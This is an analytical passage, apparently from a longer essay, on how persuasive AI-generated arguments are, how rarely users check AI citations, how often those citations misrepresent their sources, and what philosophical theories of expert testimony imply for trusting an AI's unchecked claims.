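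In another version, the AI was told to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. Its replies shrank from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the standard version. This doesn't clearly contradict the idea that more claims persuade more, because the AI mostly cut pleasantries and kept its evidence. It still made 17.7 claims per conversation, down from 26.2 but about 50% more than the slowed-down AI made in the 2026 experiments.

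The experiment was also too small to detect a modest loss of persuasion. Costello and colleagues calculate that it could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect. At the 2025 figure of 0.30 points per claim, losing 8.5 claims should reduce the effect by about 2.6 points. If each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, the reduction should be about 1.5 points. The result counts somewhat against the larger estimate, since the 95% interval runs from 1.5 points worse than the standard version to 6.9 points better. But political opinions and conspiracy beliefs may respond differently, so this comparison deserves little weight. A good test would compare, say, three claims with thirty.

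In a second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the participant's belief had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, so people can evidently change their minds a good deal without a long exchange.

### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between claims and persuasion, and say that their data cannot tell them apart.

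The simplest explanation is that each claim gives the user another reason. A user who believes what the AI says about shop takings, bus delays and air pollution has three reasons to support the charge instead of one. This would explain why removing the facts made the AI so much less persuasive in the conspiracy experiment, and why inaccurate claims are associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, as long as listeners can't tell which are which. If this is what happens in version A, the user is responding sensibly to what they take to be evidence. They will end up with a reasonable view if the claims are true and fairly chosen, as the rival to the restraint rule requires.

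A longer list may also persuade more people just because it is more likely to include the one claim that matters to a particular listener, even if the other claims do nothing. One user may care only about shops, and another only about whether nurses on night shifts would have to pay. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of changing a person's mind. The chance that at least one does so is 14% with three claims, 46% with 12 and 85% with 37.

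Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on finding the right counterevidence, not on the amount of it. Their AI was in a good position to find it, because participants had already explained why they believed a conspiracy theory. But in some of the 2025 experiments, giving the model the listener's opinion and their explanation of it barely helped. If success depended on finding the right claim, that information should have helped a lot. Perhaps it didn't because the models could learn the same things by talking to people.

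If this explanation is right, an AI could show restraint without becoming much less persuasive. It could ask the user what worries them and answer with two or three claims about that, as version B does.

The remaining possibility is that people take the number of claims itself as a sign of a strong case. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) suggest in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people may learn the rule that "length implies strength" if strong messages have usually been longer in their experience. They cite a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which people who seemed to be following such rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three.

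Judging a case by the number of claims makes some sense with human speakers, because a person with a weak case tends to run out of things to say, but an AI does not. If it can produce thirty claims for a congestion charge and thirty against, the user can't learn which side is right from the fact that it gave thirty. A user who changed their mind because of the number would have made a mistake even if every claim was true. Of the three explanations, this one most strongly supports the restraint rule.

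There is little evidence that people treat the length of an argument as a sign of its strength. The AI's persuasive advantage over humans was larger among listeners who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 for those who knew more). People who know little have more reason to judge an argument by its length, but they also have more to learn from it. The follow-up survey suggests that listeners weren't relying on length. Opinions that people change without much thought usually fade faster, yet the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did, with 14% of it left compared with 5%. That comparison is also uncertain, because so little of the human effect remained.

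A more direct test would be to keep the AI's best claims the same and add true but irrelevant ones. The additions should make the AI more persuasive if people treat the number of claims as a sign of strength, but not if claims work only as reasons. None of these experiments tried this. All three explanations could also be partly true, in proportions that vary between listeners.

### Opinions and actions

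Claims may change what people think without changing what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty (*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*). Only people who entered their name and email address and pressed the button counted as having signed. In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 participants, talking to the AI about the petition made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than talking to it about something unrelated.

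The researchers randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each persuasive conversation. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for the petition but the worst for getting people to sign it, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others raised signing by 23.7 points.

How much people said they had learned followed the same pattern. In the first experiment, the conditions in which people reported learning more also shifted opinion more (the correlation was 0.87), but they produced no more signatures (−0.15). The evidence that claim density in particular doesn't drive action is indirect, because it relies on these reports and on the fact that the same kind of prompt had greatly increased the number of claims in the 2025 experiments.

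One likely reason for the difference is that opinions shifted mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who already agrees doesn't need thirty facts to sign, and may only need to be asked. So if version A persuades a user to support the congestion charge, that user may be no more likely to write to the council about it.

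Facts can still help prompt action if they are about the action. In the last of the experiments against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what donations to Save the Children achieve, and then let listeners give away any part of a £1 bonus. Listeners gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who heard professional canvassers for the same charity gave 7 pence more. Because the canvassers used their own methods, the comparison doesn't show that the facts made the difference. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

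### Persuasion without instructions

In nearly all these experiments, someone had told the AI to persuade. The AI in version A may have had no such instruction, and most people who ask a chatbot for information or advice do not expect an argument.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult things, and turned each into a question. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered these questions and replied to follow-ups in simulated conversations. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also labelled each reply using a list of 40 techniques.

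It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of replies. Of 372 comments people wrote under the same posts, 63% used a technique and 23% appealed to logic. The models also cited evidence more often than people did, while people used negative emotions and personal experience more often. In conversations about mental health, the models mostly used encouragement instead.

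The near-100% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the list includes encouragement, compliments and invitations to reflect, and it would be hard to give useful advice without doing something on it. A doctor who explains why a patient should finish a course of antibiotics is also appealing to logic. But the audit does suggest that models use reasons and evidence by default, and these are what moved opinion in the experiments.

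Explicit instructions to persuade still changed the models' behaviour. Appeals to logic rose to 77%, and invitations to reflect fell by almost 18 points, to 4%. Poungpeth and colleagues did not count claims, so their audit can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary answer looks like version A. They also did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, because a language model also played the user.

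## How often people check, and whether they notice errors

The user in version B opened the AI's link and found the right row of the table, but few people go that far. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* found that when Google put an AI summary at the top of a results page in March 2025, American users clicked on one of the summary's sources in 1% of visits. So the user in version A, who opened none of the links, is typical, and many users wouldn't open version B's table either.

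The restraint rule, as stated, requires only that the user be able to check the evidence, so version B may comply even if they don't. A user who never opens the table relies on the AI's word in version B much as in version A. But with B, a user who doubted the figure could check it in a minute.

### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest that people click far more often. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers six countries. Among people who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK study that Ipsos ran for a publishers' body, in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response.

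These figures measure different things. The Reuters Institute counted people and Pew counted visits, so someone who opens sources only when a question matters to them may truthfully say "sometimes" and still click once in a hundred searches. Ipsos asked about an intention, and only about media links. In a 2026 survey of 27 markets, about 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked from chatbots to news sources, but only about a tenth had used a chatbot for news in the previous week. Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the survey report, warns in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that people may not remember what they do, or may give the answer that sounds better.

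Counting people rather than visits can't explain the whole gap between the survey and the tracking data. If a third of people clicked on a source in just half of the summaries they saw, and saw as many summaries as everyone else, about 17% of visits would include a click. Pew found a click on a source in 1% of visits, or 9% when clicks on the ordinary search results below the summary are included. The Reuters Institute's description of its survey as "broadly in line" with the tracking data seems to understate this gap.

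Pew's figure may be somewhat low. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) explain in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that they counted only the first three sources in each summary, and that they collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have cited different pages. On a phone, Google may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". But even if the true rate were five times as high, users would leave the sources unopened in 95% of visits.

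Many of those visits probably gave people no reason to check. Half the summaries were 67 words or shorter, and someone who wants to know when a film came out rarely needs a second source. Pew's 1% is an average over all kinds of search, and people may check more often when an AI is trying to change their mind about a local charge.

### Clicking and checking

Clicking a link doesn't mean that someone checked the answer. The Reuters Institute found that 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to check, we would expect those who distrusted the answers to click more. Perhaps people mostly use the links to read more about something they already believe, or perhaps those who click find that the pages match the answers and come to trust the answers for that reason.

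People can also check without clicking. One respondent in the same survey described reading the AI's answer and then going back to compare it with another source. A user who knows the town's high street may recognize a false claim about it without consulting a source. Click rates can therefore overstate or understate how much people check.

Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't seem to make them use the links much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used references most with ChatGPT, where their hover rate was about 22% and their click rate about 12%. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few to give reliable rates, but use was low across all nine systems.

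Experts who check work for others may not be much more thorough. In a small survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 scientific reviewers said they did not thoroughly check the references in papers they reviewed, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. A user who can't judge an economics article may reasonably rely on the journal to have vetted it, but the journal's reviewers may not have checked the article's sources.

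### What citations do to trust

Citations could still influence people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers cut the answers to at most three sentences and randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one, or five. The citations were either search results for that answer or links from other participants' questions.

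Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The study changed only the number of citations and kept the answer the same, so it doesn't show whether thirty cited claims would persuade people more than three would.

Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once. Moving the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address, was enough to count as checking. The address can show whether a source looks relevant, but not whether it supports the answer.

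Even these light checks may have affected trust. People trusted random citations less than valid ones, although both appeared as a plain number in brackets until someone hovered over them. Unless the difference was due to chance, it must have come from people who looked. Some may have seen one irrelevant link and become warier of later answers. People also gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but they may have checked the answers they already doubted.

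Checking seems to have offered less protection in a larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed people real Google AI summaries on nine subjects, with or without references. References increased trust, and invented or broken ones increased it as much as valid ones. Ding's random links came from other people's questions, so the web address alone could often reveal the mismatch, but an invented reference on the right subject may be harder to spot.

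References clearly raised trust in answers about inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about gun control, immigration or taxes. People may have had firmer views on the last three subjects. If so, references would matter most to a user who has thought little about a subject such as congestion charges. Li and Aral did not test that explanation. Both experiments used AI answers from 2024, when fewer people were used to seeing citations in them.

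### How often a citation supports its sentence

In version A, the cited pages nearly always support the text. Real systems are much less reliable, so it matters more that people trust citations without opening them. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network, to ten AI models with web search, then had another model compare 761,495 citations with the pages behind them. In 30.6% of cases, the sentence did not faithfully reflect the page. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a version of Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model.

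In most of these failures, the linked page did not contain the claim at all. The claim might still be true, since a model can attach the wrong link to a correct sentence, but the user cannot quickly confirm it. Seo and colleagues could retrieve pages from only 58% of the web addresses. They think the true failure rates are higher, because the missing pages were mostly on forums.

A faithful citation can also point to a poor source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Seo and colleagues judged 27.1% of sources unsuitable for their subject, and models that cited more suitable sources tended to represent them less faithfully. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42% of the time. Claude Haiku represented its sources most faithfully, but 30% of them were unsuitable.

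As the number of citations per reply grew, the share that misrepresented their source fell from 35% to 28%, while the share that used unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 31%. So a version A from a real system wouldn't necessarily cite more carelessly than a version B, though it would contain more bad citations in total.

At the average failure rate, and assuming that failures are independent, a user who opened two links at random would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one that didn't support its sentence. Many users could therefore learn something useful about how carefully their AI cites by checking two links, but few check even one.

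Answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse, which makes them harder for users to check. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI summaries in late 2025 and again in early 2026, and about nine in ten were correct, the Miami Herald reports. Accuracy improved when Google moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge correctness and a model of its own to judge support, and adjusted the results using a hand-checked sample.

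### Whether people notice a bad adviser

People might not need to open links if they could tell from the conversation when an AI was wrong. In the experiments on political persuasion, listeners had little sense of which persuaders were inaccurate, but they had only one conversation to judge by. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people hold five conversations with the same assistant.

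The participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with the assistant and answered those five again. The researchers told them not to look anything up, so the experiments tested what people notice unaided.

The third experiment had 420 students. In the first four rounds, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth round, it argued for a wrong answer with every student, on the question that the student had been most confidently right about. Half the groups learned the correct answer after each round. The table shows the share of students who ended up accepting the wrong answer in the fifth round.

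| Assistant's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant that had been wrong four times was at least as persuasive as the one that had been right four times. The ten-point difference in its favour could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students learned to resist the assistant that had been wrong.

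Feedback showing that the assistant had been right four times also made students much easier to mislead on the fifth question, although nearly all of them had started out sure of the right answer. Users come to trust an AI that passes every quick check in the same way, and may then accept the one claim it gets wrong.

The assistant was even more persuasive when students were unsure of their own answers. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the last question was one the student had felt least sure about. Between 88% and 90% switched to the assistant's answer, regardless of its accuracy on earlier questions, while the researchers estimate that only about 40% would have switched by chance. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, 61% switched on such a question even after seeing the assistant get four out of four wrong.

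People did notice some bad arguments. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, among students who had no feedback and at first disagreed with the assistant, 81% came to agree with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But those who resisted a wrong answer did not trust the assistant less in the last round.

People were better at telling a true argument from a false one when they were already confident in their own answer. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that being right made the assistant about 17 points more persuasive with people who were 90% confident, but only one point more with people who were 50% confident. The user in the congestion charge case was worried about shops but had no settled view, so they were probably closer to the 50% group.

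False arguments may also be harder to spot when they come from an AI. In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for a right answer and 33% when arguing for a wrong one. GPT-5 persuaded them 78% and 63% of the time. The gap looks much smaller for the AI, but the experiment wasn't large enough to rule out chance.

When GPT-5 argued for a right answer, it still said something false in about 5% of conversations. In nearly half of these, it got wrong how tall Mount Everest would be if Earth were the size of a billiard ball. In one example it gave about 0.15 mm, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. Someone who accepted the right answer would probably have remembered the wrong height as well.

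These questions had definite answers that the researchers could reveal within minutes, but a user who changes their mind about a congestion charge may wait years for any feedback.

### Displays that make checking easier

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps people decide whether to accept an AI's answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. On their view, it isn't enough for developers to have the AI describe how it reached its conclusion. They also thought that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Version B's link to a single table is the kind of help they had in mind. An account of how economists estimate shop takings would mostly give the user more to take on trust.

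The third experiment by Jones and colleagues offers a partial test, because some students got only a one-line message naming an answer. Without feedback, they accepted these hints about as often when they were wrong (32%) as when they were right (25%). Students who could discuss the question were better at telling right from wrong (81% against 48%), so explanation helped, as Fok and Weld would expect for questions that a student can partly work through. But explanation also made wrong answers more persuasive. On the last question, which the students had been sure about, 42% accepted the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint.

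*PaperTrail* (2026) describes a display that breaks an AI's answers to scholarly questions into claims and shows the evidence for each. Its 26 participants trusted the AI less with this display than with an ordinary one, but the researchers detected no change in how much they relied on it. With so few people, they could have missed a modest change. Li and Aral tested two versions of coloured highlighting, one that marked only the passages where the AI was unsure and another that also marked those where it was confident. Both made people trust the answers less, and neither led them to click more.

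Explanations also don't help people who ignore them, as some participants in *Trust Me on This* (2026) did when they felt they already understood the subject.

Where the sources appear on the screen makes some difference. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people use an AI to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. Each person had to cite at least four sources. The AI supplied about 26 citations in a typical conversation, and each person saw them in one of four ways: in a list that opened with a click, on cards that popped up under the mouse, at the foot of each reply, or in a sidebar next to the sentences they supported.

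With every display, people opened less than one source per round of conversation. The pop-up card group cited an average of 5.4 sources in their essays but opened a source only 1.2 times. The sidebar group cited 5.5 and opened a source 2.6 times. Participants had usually seen a title and a snippet, but many evidently cited evidence they hadn't read. People with the clickable list read the longest, about 69 seconds in total compared with 23 for the pop-up cards, perhaps because those who chose to open the list were ready to read.

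As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar wrote better-reasoned essays, according to an AI grader, while scores with the clickable list stayed flat or fell. With few citations, the sidebar group did worse. By the published estimates, the sidebar starts to help at roughly 20 citations, so it might suit a reply like version A but would probably be a distraction with version B's single link. None of the displays had a detectable effect on trust. He and Liu did not plant any false citations, so the essay scores can't show whether a sidebar would help anyone catch one.

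## When it is reasonable to believe what one cannot check

Users who check nothing aren't necessarily careless. Everyone believes a great deal on other people's word, and Plato asked whether a person can tell a real doctor from an impostor. If the user in version A has good reason to rely on the AI, they may be right to change their mind without opening any links.

### Why thinking for oneself can be a mistake

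Hardwig argued that deferring to an expert is often more rational than thinking a question through alone. He was rejecting the ideal, which he found in Kant, that a rational person thinks for themselves. Nobody can look into every subject properly, so someone who never took an expert's word would hold cruder and less tested beliefs than the experts could have given them.

A patient who doubts their cardiologist can ask other doctors, but then has to rely on those doctors. The patient can also raise objections, but only someone with medical training can tell whether an objection is any good. Hardwig concluded that a layperson may have to accept that their objection fails even though it still seems good to them.

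Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. He added that most footnotes citing other work are appeals to authority. So when version A cites a dozen sources that the user won't read, it relies on the same kind of trust that scientists place in each other. But Hardwig thought a biased or dishonest expert matters less to other experts, who can test the arguments and will find the problem. Laypeople like the user can't do that, so he thought they could refuse to defer if they have grounds to think an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues.

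When experts disagree, Hardwig advises suspending judgement if possible, and that may well apply to the effect of congestion charges on shops. Expertise about facts also doesn't extend to values. Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that an economist who knows which policies maximise national income has no special authority on whether income matters more than equality. Similarly, an AI could have excellent evidence about traffic and shop takings, but that evidence would not settle how the user should weigh a shopkeeper's losses against cleaner air.

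Hardwig also held that a layperson who defers has no evidence for the claim itself, only evidence that the expert knows the subject. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this, and so does Worsnip. They say that if a reliable person tells you something, that is evidence for it. On their view, one can ask how far an AI's word should raise the user's confidence, as with any other evidence.

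### Goldman's reply

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worried that Hardwig's account left laypeople to trust experts blindly. He agreed that a novice usually can't follow an expert's reasons, but thought the novice might still have reasons for trusting one expert more than another. He imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has to decide whom to believe without time to learn the subject.

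Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can, so exoteric statements are roughly the checkable ones. The same statement can be esoteric for one person and exoteric for another, and its status can change over time. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will know. Likewise, a user can't tell in advance whether a charge will shorten their bus journey, but they can time the journey once the charge is in force.

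Goldman then distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a belief. In direct justification, the listener becomes justified in believing the premises and in believing that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, the listener notices how well someone argues, infers that this person knows the subject, and concludes that the person's conclusion is probably right. Goldman's example is a debate in which one expert answers every point and the other answers none. The novice can't judge the answers, but may reasonably take the pattern as a sign of who knows more.

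In these terms, the table in version B gives the user direct justification for one premise. A user who checks nothing in version A has only indirect justification, which comes from the impression that the AI is well informed.

Besides the experts' arguments, Goldman lists four other kinds of evidence a novice might have: whether other experts agree, how third parties rate each expert (including formal credentials), what interests or biases each has, and how often each has been right before. He thought the last might be the most useful.

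### What a user can find out about an AI

The user has plenty of arguments from the AI but no opponent to compare it with, and the AI might argue the other side just as well if asked. Its speed is even weaker evidence that it is well informed. A person who answers an objection instantly has probably heard it before, whereas the AI in the persuasion experiments began answering in under a second on every issue. Goldman warned that even among people, skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

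The user could ask a second AI whether it agrees. How much its agreement is worth depends on how it came to agree, as Goldman shows with Bayes' rule. Let *H* be the conclusion, and let *X* and *Y* stand for each source's endorsing it. Together they multiply the odds of *H* by

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

If the second source would agree with the first just as often when *H* is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. This holds whether the second source copies the first always or only four times in ten. A thousand followers who repeat whatever their guru says therefore add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

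Worsnip cites the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's reply that real experts check some of each other's work, so their agreement usually adds evidence. It is less clear that agreement between AI systems does. A Google paper, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), warns that systems trained on overlapping data for similar objectives may all frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. A second AI could then repeat the first one's mistake.

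For third-party ratings, the user can look at benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores. Marchal and colleagues say that most tests of factual accuracy consist of narrow questions from fixed collections. They want agreed standards of competence for each subject before an AI takes on specialist work. The user can learn little about an AI's competence in transport economics from its high score on a medical exam.

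It is often easy to find out what interests a human expert has, and those interests can matter a lot. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. With an AI, the user would want to know who deployed it and with what instructions. A group campaigning for the charge could tell a chatbot to argue for it, and the user might never see the instruction.

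The user could look for signs of fairness instead. Loi thinks a speaker who goes against their apparent interests can deserve extra trust, if they lose something by doing so. But Loi also mentions a well-known guide to persuasion that recommends admitting a weakness early, because audiences may take the admission as honesty. If version A mentions a city where takings fell, the user can't easily tell whether that is a fair selection of evidence or a persuasive technique.

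A track record is harder to fake. The user may have asked the same AI about a faulty boiler and seen whether its advice worked. Goldman argues that repeated successes of this kind are good evidence of expertise, because someone guessing would rarely pick the right repair from so many possible ones. But a user gets this evidence mainly in subjects where results show quickly, unlike road pricing.

A fluent, well-read arguer can therefore imitate several of the signs that Goldman lists. It can answer every objection, concede a point or two, and make it seem that others agree by choosing whom to cite. A good result in an independent test, or a record of advice that the user has seen work, would be much harder to imitate.

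### Whether judging experts takes expertise

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that Goldman's criteria fail just when people most need them. One criterion is agreement among experts, which counts only if the experts are independent enough. But scientists rightly rely on each other all the time, and even a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust. Only someone who knows the field can tell when such reliance has become groupthink, as climate sceptics claim it has among climate scientists.

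Track records raise a similar problem. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Likewise, an AI that summarises a study accurately has shown that it can summarise, but not that it picked the right study.

Levy compares the novice who applies these criteria to an expert who pronounces on someone else's field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Both make judgements they lack the knowledge to make reliably. He doesn't deny that people use the criteria or that they can gain knowledge by doing so, but he thinks they use them to extend their existing trust to new sources. How well credentials guide them therefore depends on the quality of the institutions they already trust to award them.

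This objection is strongest for long-running public disputes in which one side works hard to look expert. It is weaker where users can see how advice turns out, and Levy grants that a better repair record can help someone choose between mechanics. But if Levy is right, a single link to a source the user already has good reason to trust would help more than twelve links to journals whose standing they can't judge.

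### What theories of testimony imply for an AI's word

Suppose the user knows almost nothing about the AI. Philosophers disagree about whether its word then counts for anything.

*The value of testimonial-based beliefs in the face of AI-generated quasi-testimony* (2024) defines reductionism as the view that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, not all of them from other testimony, and must have no further evidence that the claim is false or improbable. On this view, version A's thirty claims justify nothing until the user has something like a track record to go on. Critics reply that hardly anyone has enough first-hand evidence to justify trusting other people either. Goldman thinks children may get this evidence early, because adults talk to them about things both can see, such as a cat or a toy, and children learn from this that people usually know what they are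 talking about. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly to ask about things they can't see gets much less evidence of this kind.

Anti-reductionists such as Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that being told something is already a reason to believe it, unless there are stronger reasons not to. This view favors version A more, since the user may accept each claim until something counts against it. But evidence against the speaker can easily defeat that reason. In one of Goldman's examples, a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears someone describe the passing traffic and may well believe the description, but then opens their eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A user who learns how often AI citations fail to support the text may have a similar but weaker reason for doubt. As Goldman notes, Foley's version also depends partly on other people being like oneself. A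 language model may not be similar enough.

On the assurance view, which Hinchman and Moran hold in different forms, a speaker gives the listener a reason to believe by taking responsibility for what they say. Many philosophers doubt that an AI can do this. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that if nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions, nobody can hold it to account for its claims. *AI Assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) argues that only something others can sanction can make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn think models fine-tuned for correctness may produce genuine descriptions of the world but still fail this test.

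*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that most researchers hold a chatbot's owners responsible for what it says, but argues that people can't make sense of talking to a chatbot without treating the chatbot itself as responsible. If the owners don't accept responsibility and the AI can't, then on the assurance view nobody takes responsibility for the thirty statements in version A.

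A user may still learn from an AI's claims without being able to check them. In *Real and Fake Testimony*, Fricker (2023) calls the output of systems like ChatGPT fake testimony because it only mimics an intentional act of communication. She had earlier said the same of recorded train announcements. But according to Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Fricker accepts that someone who discovers that a machine is speaking can still have a good basis for believing it. Travellers believe the announcements because the railway's system is usually right. A reliable AI could be worth believing for the same reason, though the user would lose the right to blame it if it were wrong.

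Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for AI output that seems to the listener like a human's. People do seem to treat AI answers this way. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that they take a chatbot's factual answers as an informant's word, not as a thermometer reading. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 master's thesis, suggests that philosophers should, where appropriate, simply treat an AI as if it were a human testifier. The user would then have to decide which speaker to rely on, as people already do with one another.

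Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, thinks that even blind trust can be harmless. He imagines Ted, who believes whatever his online sources tell him and knows nothing about their quality. If all that matters is having true beliefs and avoiding false ones, making Ted's sources reliable solves the problem as well as making Ted more critical would. It may also be easier, because people do barely better than chance at telling who is lying, whereas schools already vet teachers and textbooks so that pupils can trust them.

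This argument supports the rival to the restraint rule. If developers make an AI that is accurate and selects evidence fairly, users who never check will mostly end up with true beliefs. But a particular user can't learn from this argument whether they have such an AI. Ted would be just as confident if his sources were bad. The user's confidence should depend on what they have reason to think about the AI. They usually have some reason to trust it, but not enough to be certain.

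### How much a long list should count

In a simple model, an AI supports a conclusion with *n* claims that the user has not checked. The user assigns probability *t* to the AI being reliable on the subject, meaning that it states facts accurately and selects them fairly. If the conclusion is false, a reliable AI can find *n* supporting facts only with probability *qⁿ*, because each further fact is hard to find. An unreliable AI can always produce the list, by inventing facts or picking only the favorable ones. If the conclusion is true, assume that either kind of AI can produce the list.

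The chance of seeing the list is then 1 if the conclusion is true and *t*·*qⁿ* + 1 − *t* if it is false. The list should multiply the odds of the conclusion by the ratio of the two:

1 / (*t*·*qⁿ* + 1 − *t*)

As *n* grows, *qⁿ* shrinks towards zero but 1 − *t* stays the same, so the ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − *t*). With *t* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, the ratio is 1.7 for one claim, 3.3 for three, and about 5 for ten or more. A user who started with even odds should be 77% sure after three claims and never more than about 83% sure.

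In the earlier example of ten towns where takings held up, the model gives odds of 1,024 to 1 when *q* = 0.5 and the user takes every result at face value (*t* = 1). But if the user thinks the AI is 80% likely to be reliable, the same list gives odds of only about 5 to 1. They would have to be 99.9% sure the AI is reliable to get odds of even about 500 to 1.

The table shows the ratio for the claim densities in the persuasion experiments. The values of *t* and *q* are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

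| Claims | *t* = 0.8, *q* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.95, *q* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.8, *q* = 0.9 | *t* = 0.8, *q* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 19.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 37 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |

More claims sometimes deserve more weight. If *q* is 0.9, each fact is only weak evidence, and 37 claims deserve about twice as much weight as 12. Listeners in the experiments were more persuaded by 37 claims than by 12, but we can't tell from the model whether this was a mistake, because that depends on *q*.

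A long list should also make the user more suspicious of the AI. With even odds on the conclusion and *t* = 0.8, a very long list raises the probability that the AI is unreliable from 20% to about 33%, because an unreliable AI produces such lists whether or not the conclusion is true. Even a reliable AI arguing for a true conclusion may run out of good facts. Suppose it can supply each further one with probability 0.95. With *t* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, the ratio then peaks at about 3.7 with six claims and falls to 1.6 with 37, so each claim after the sixth should make the user less confident in the conclusion.

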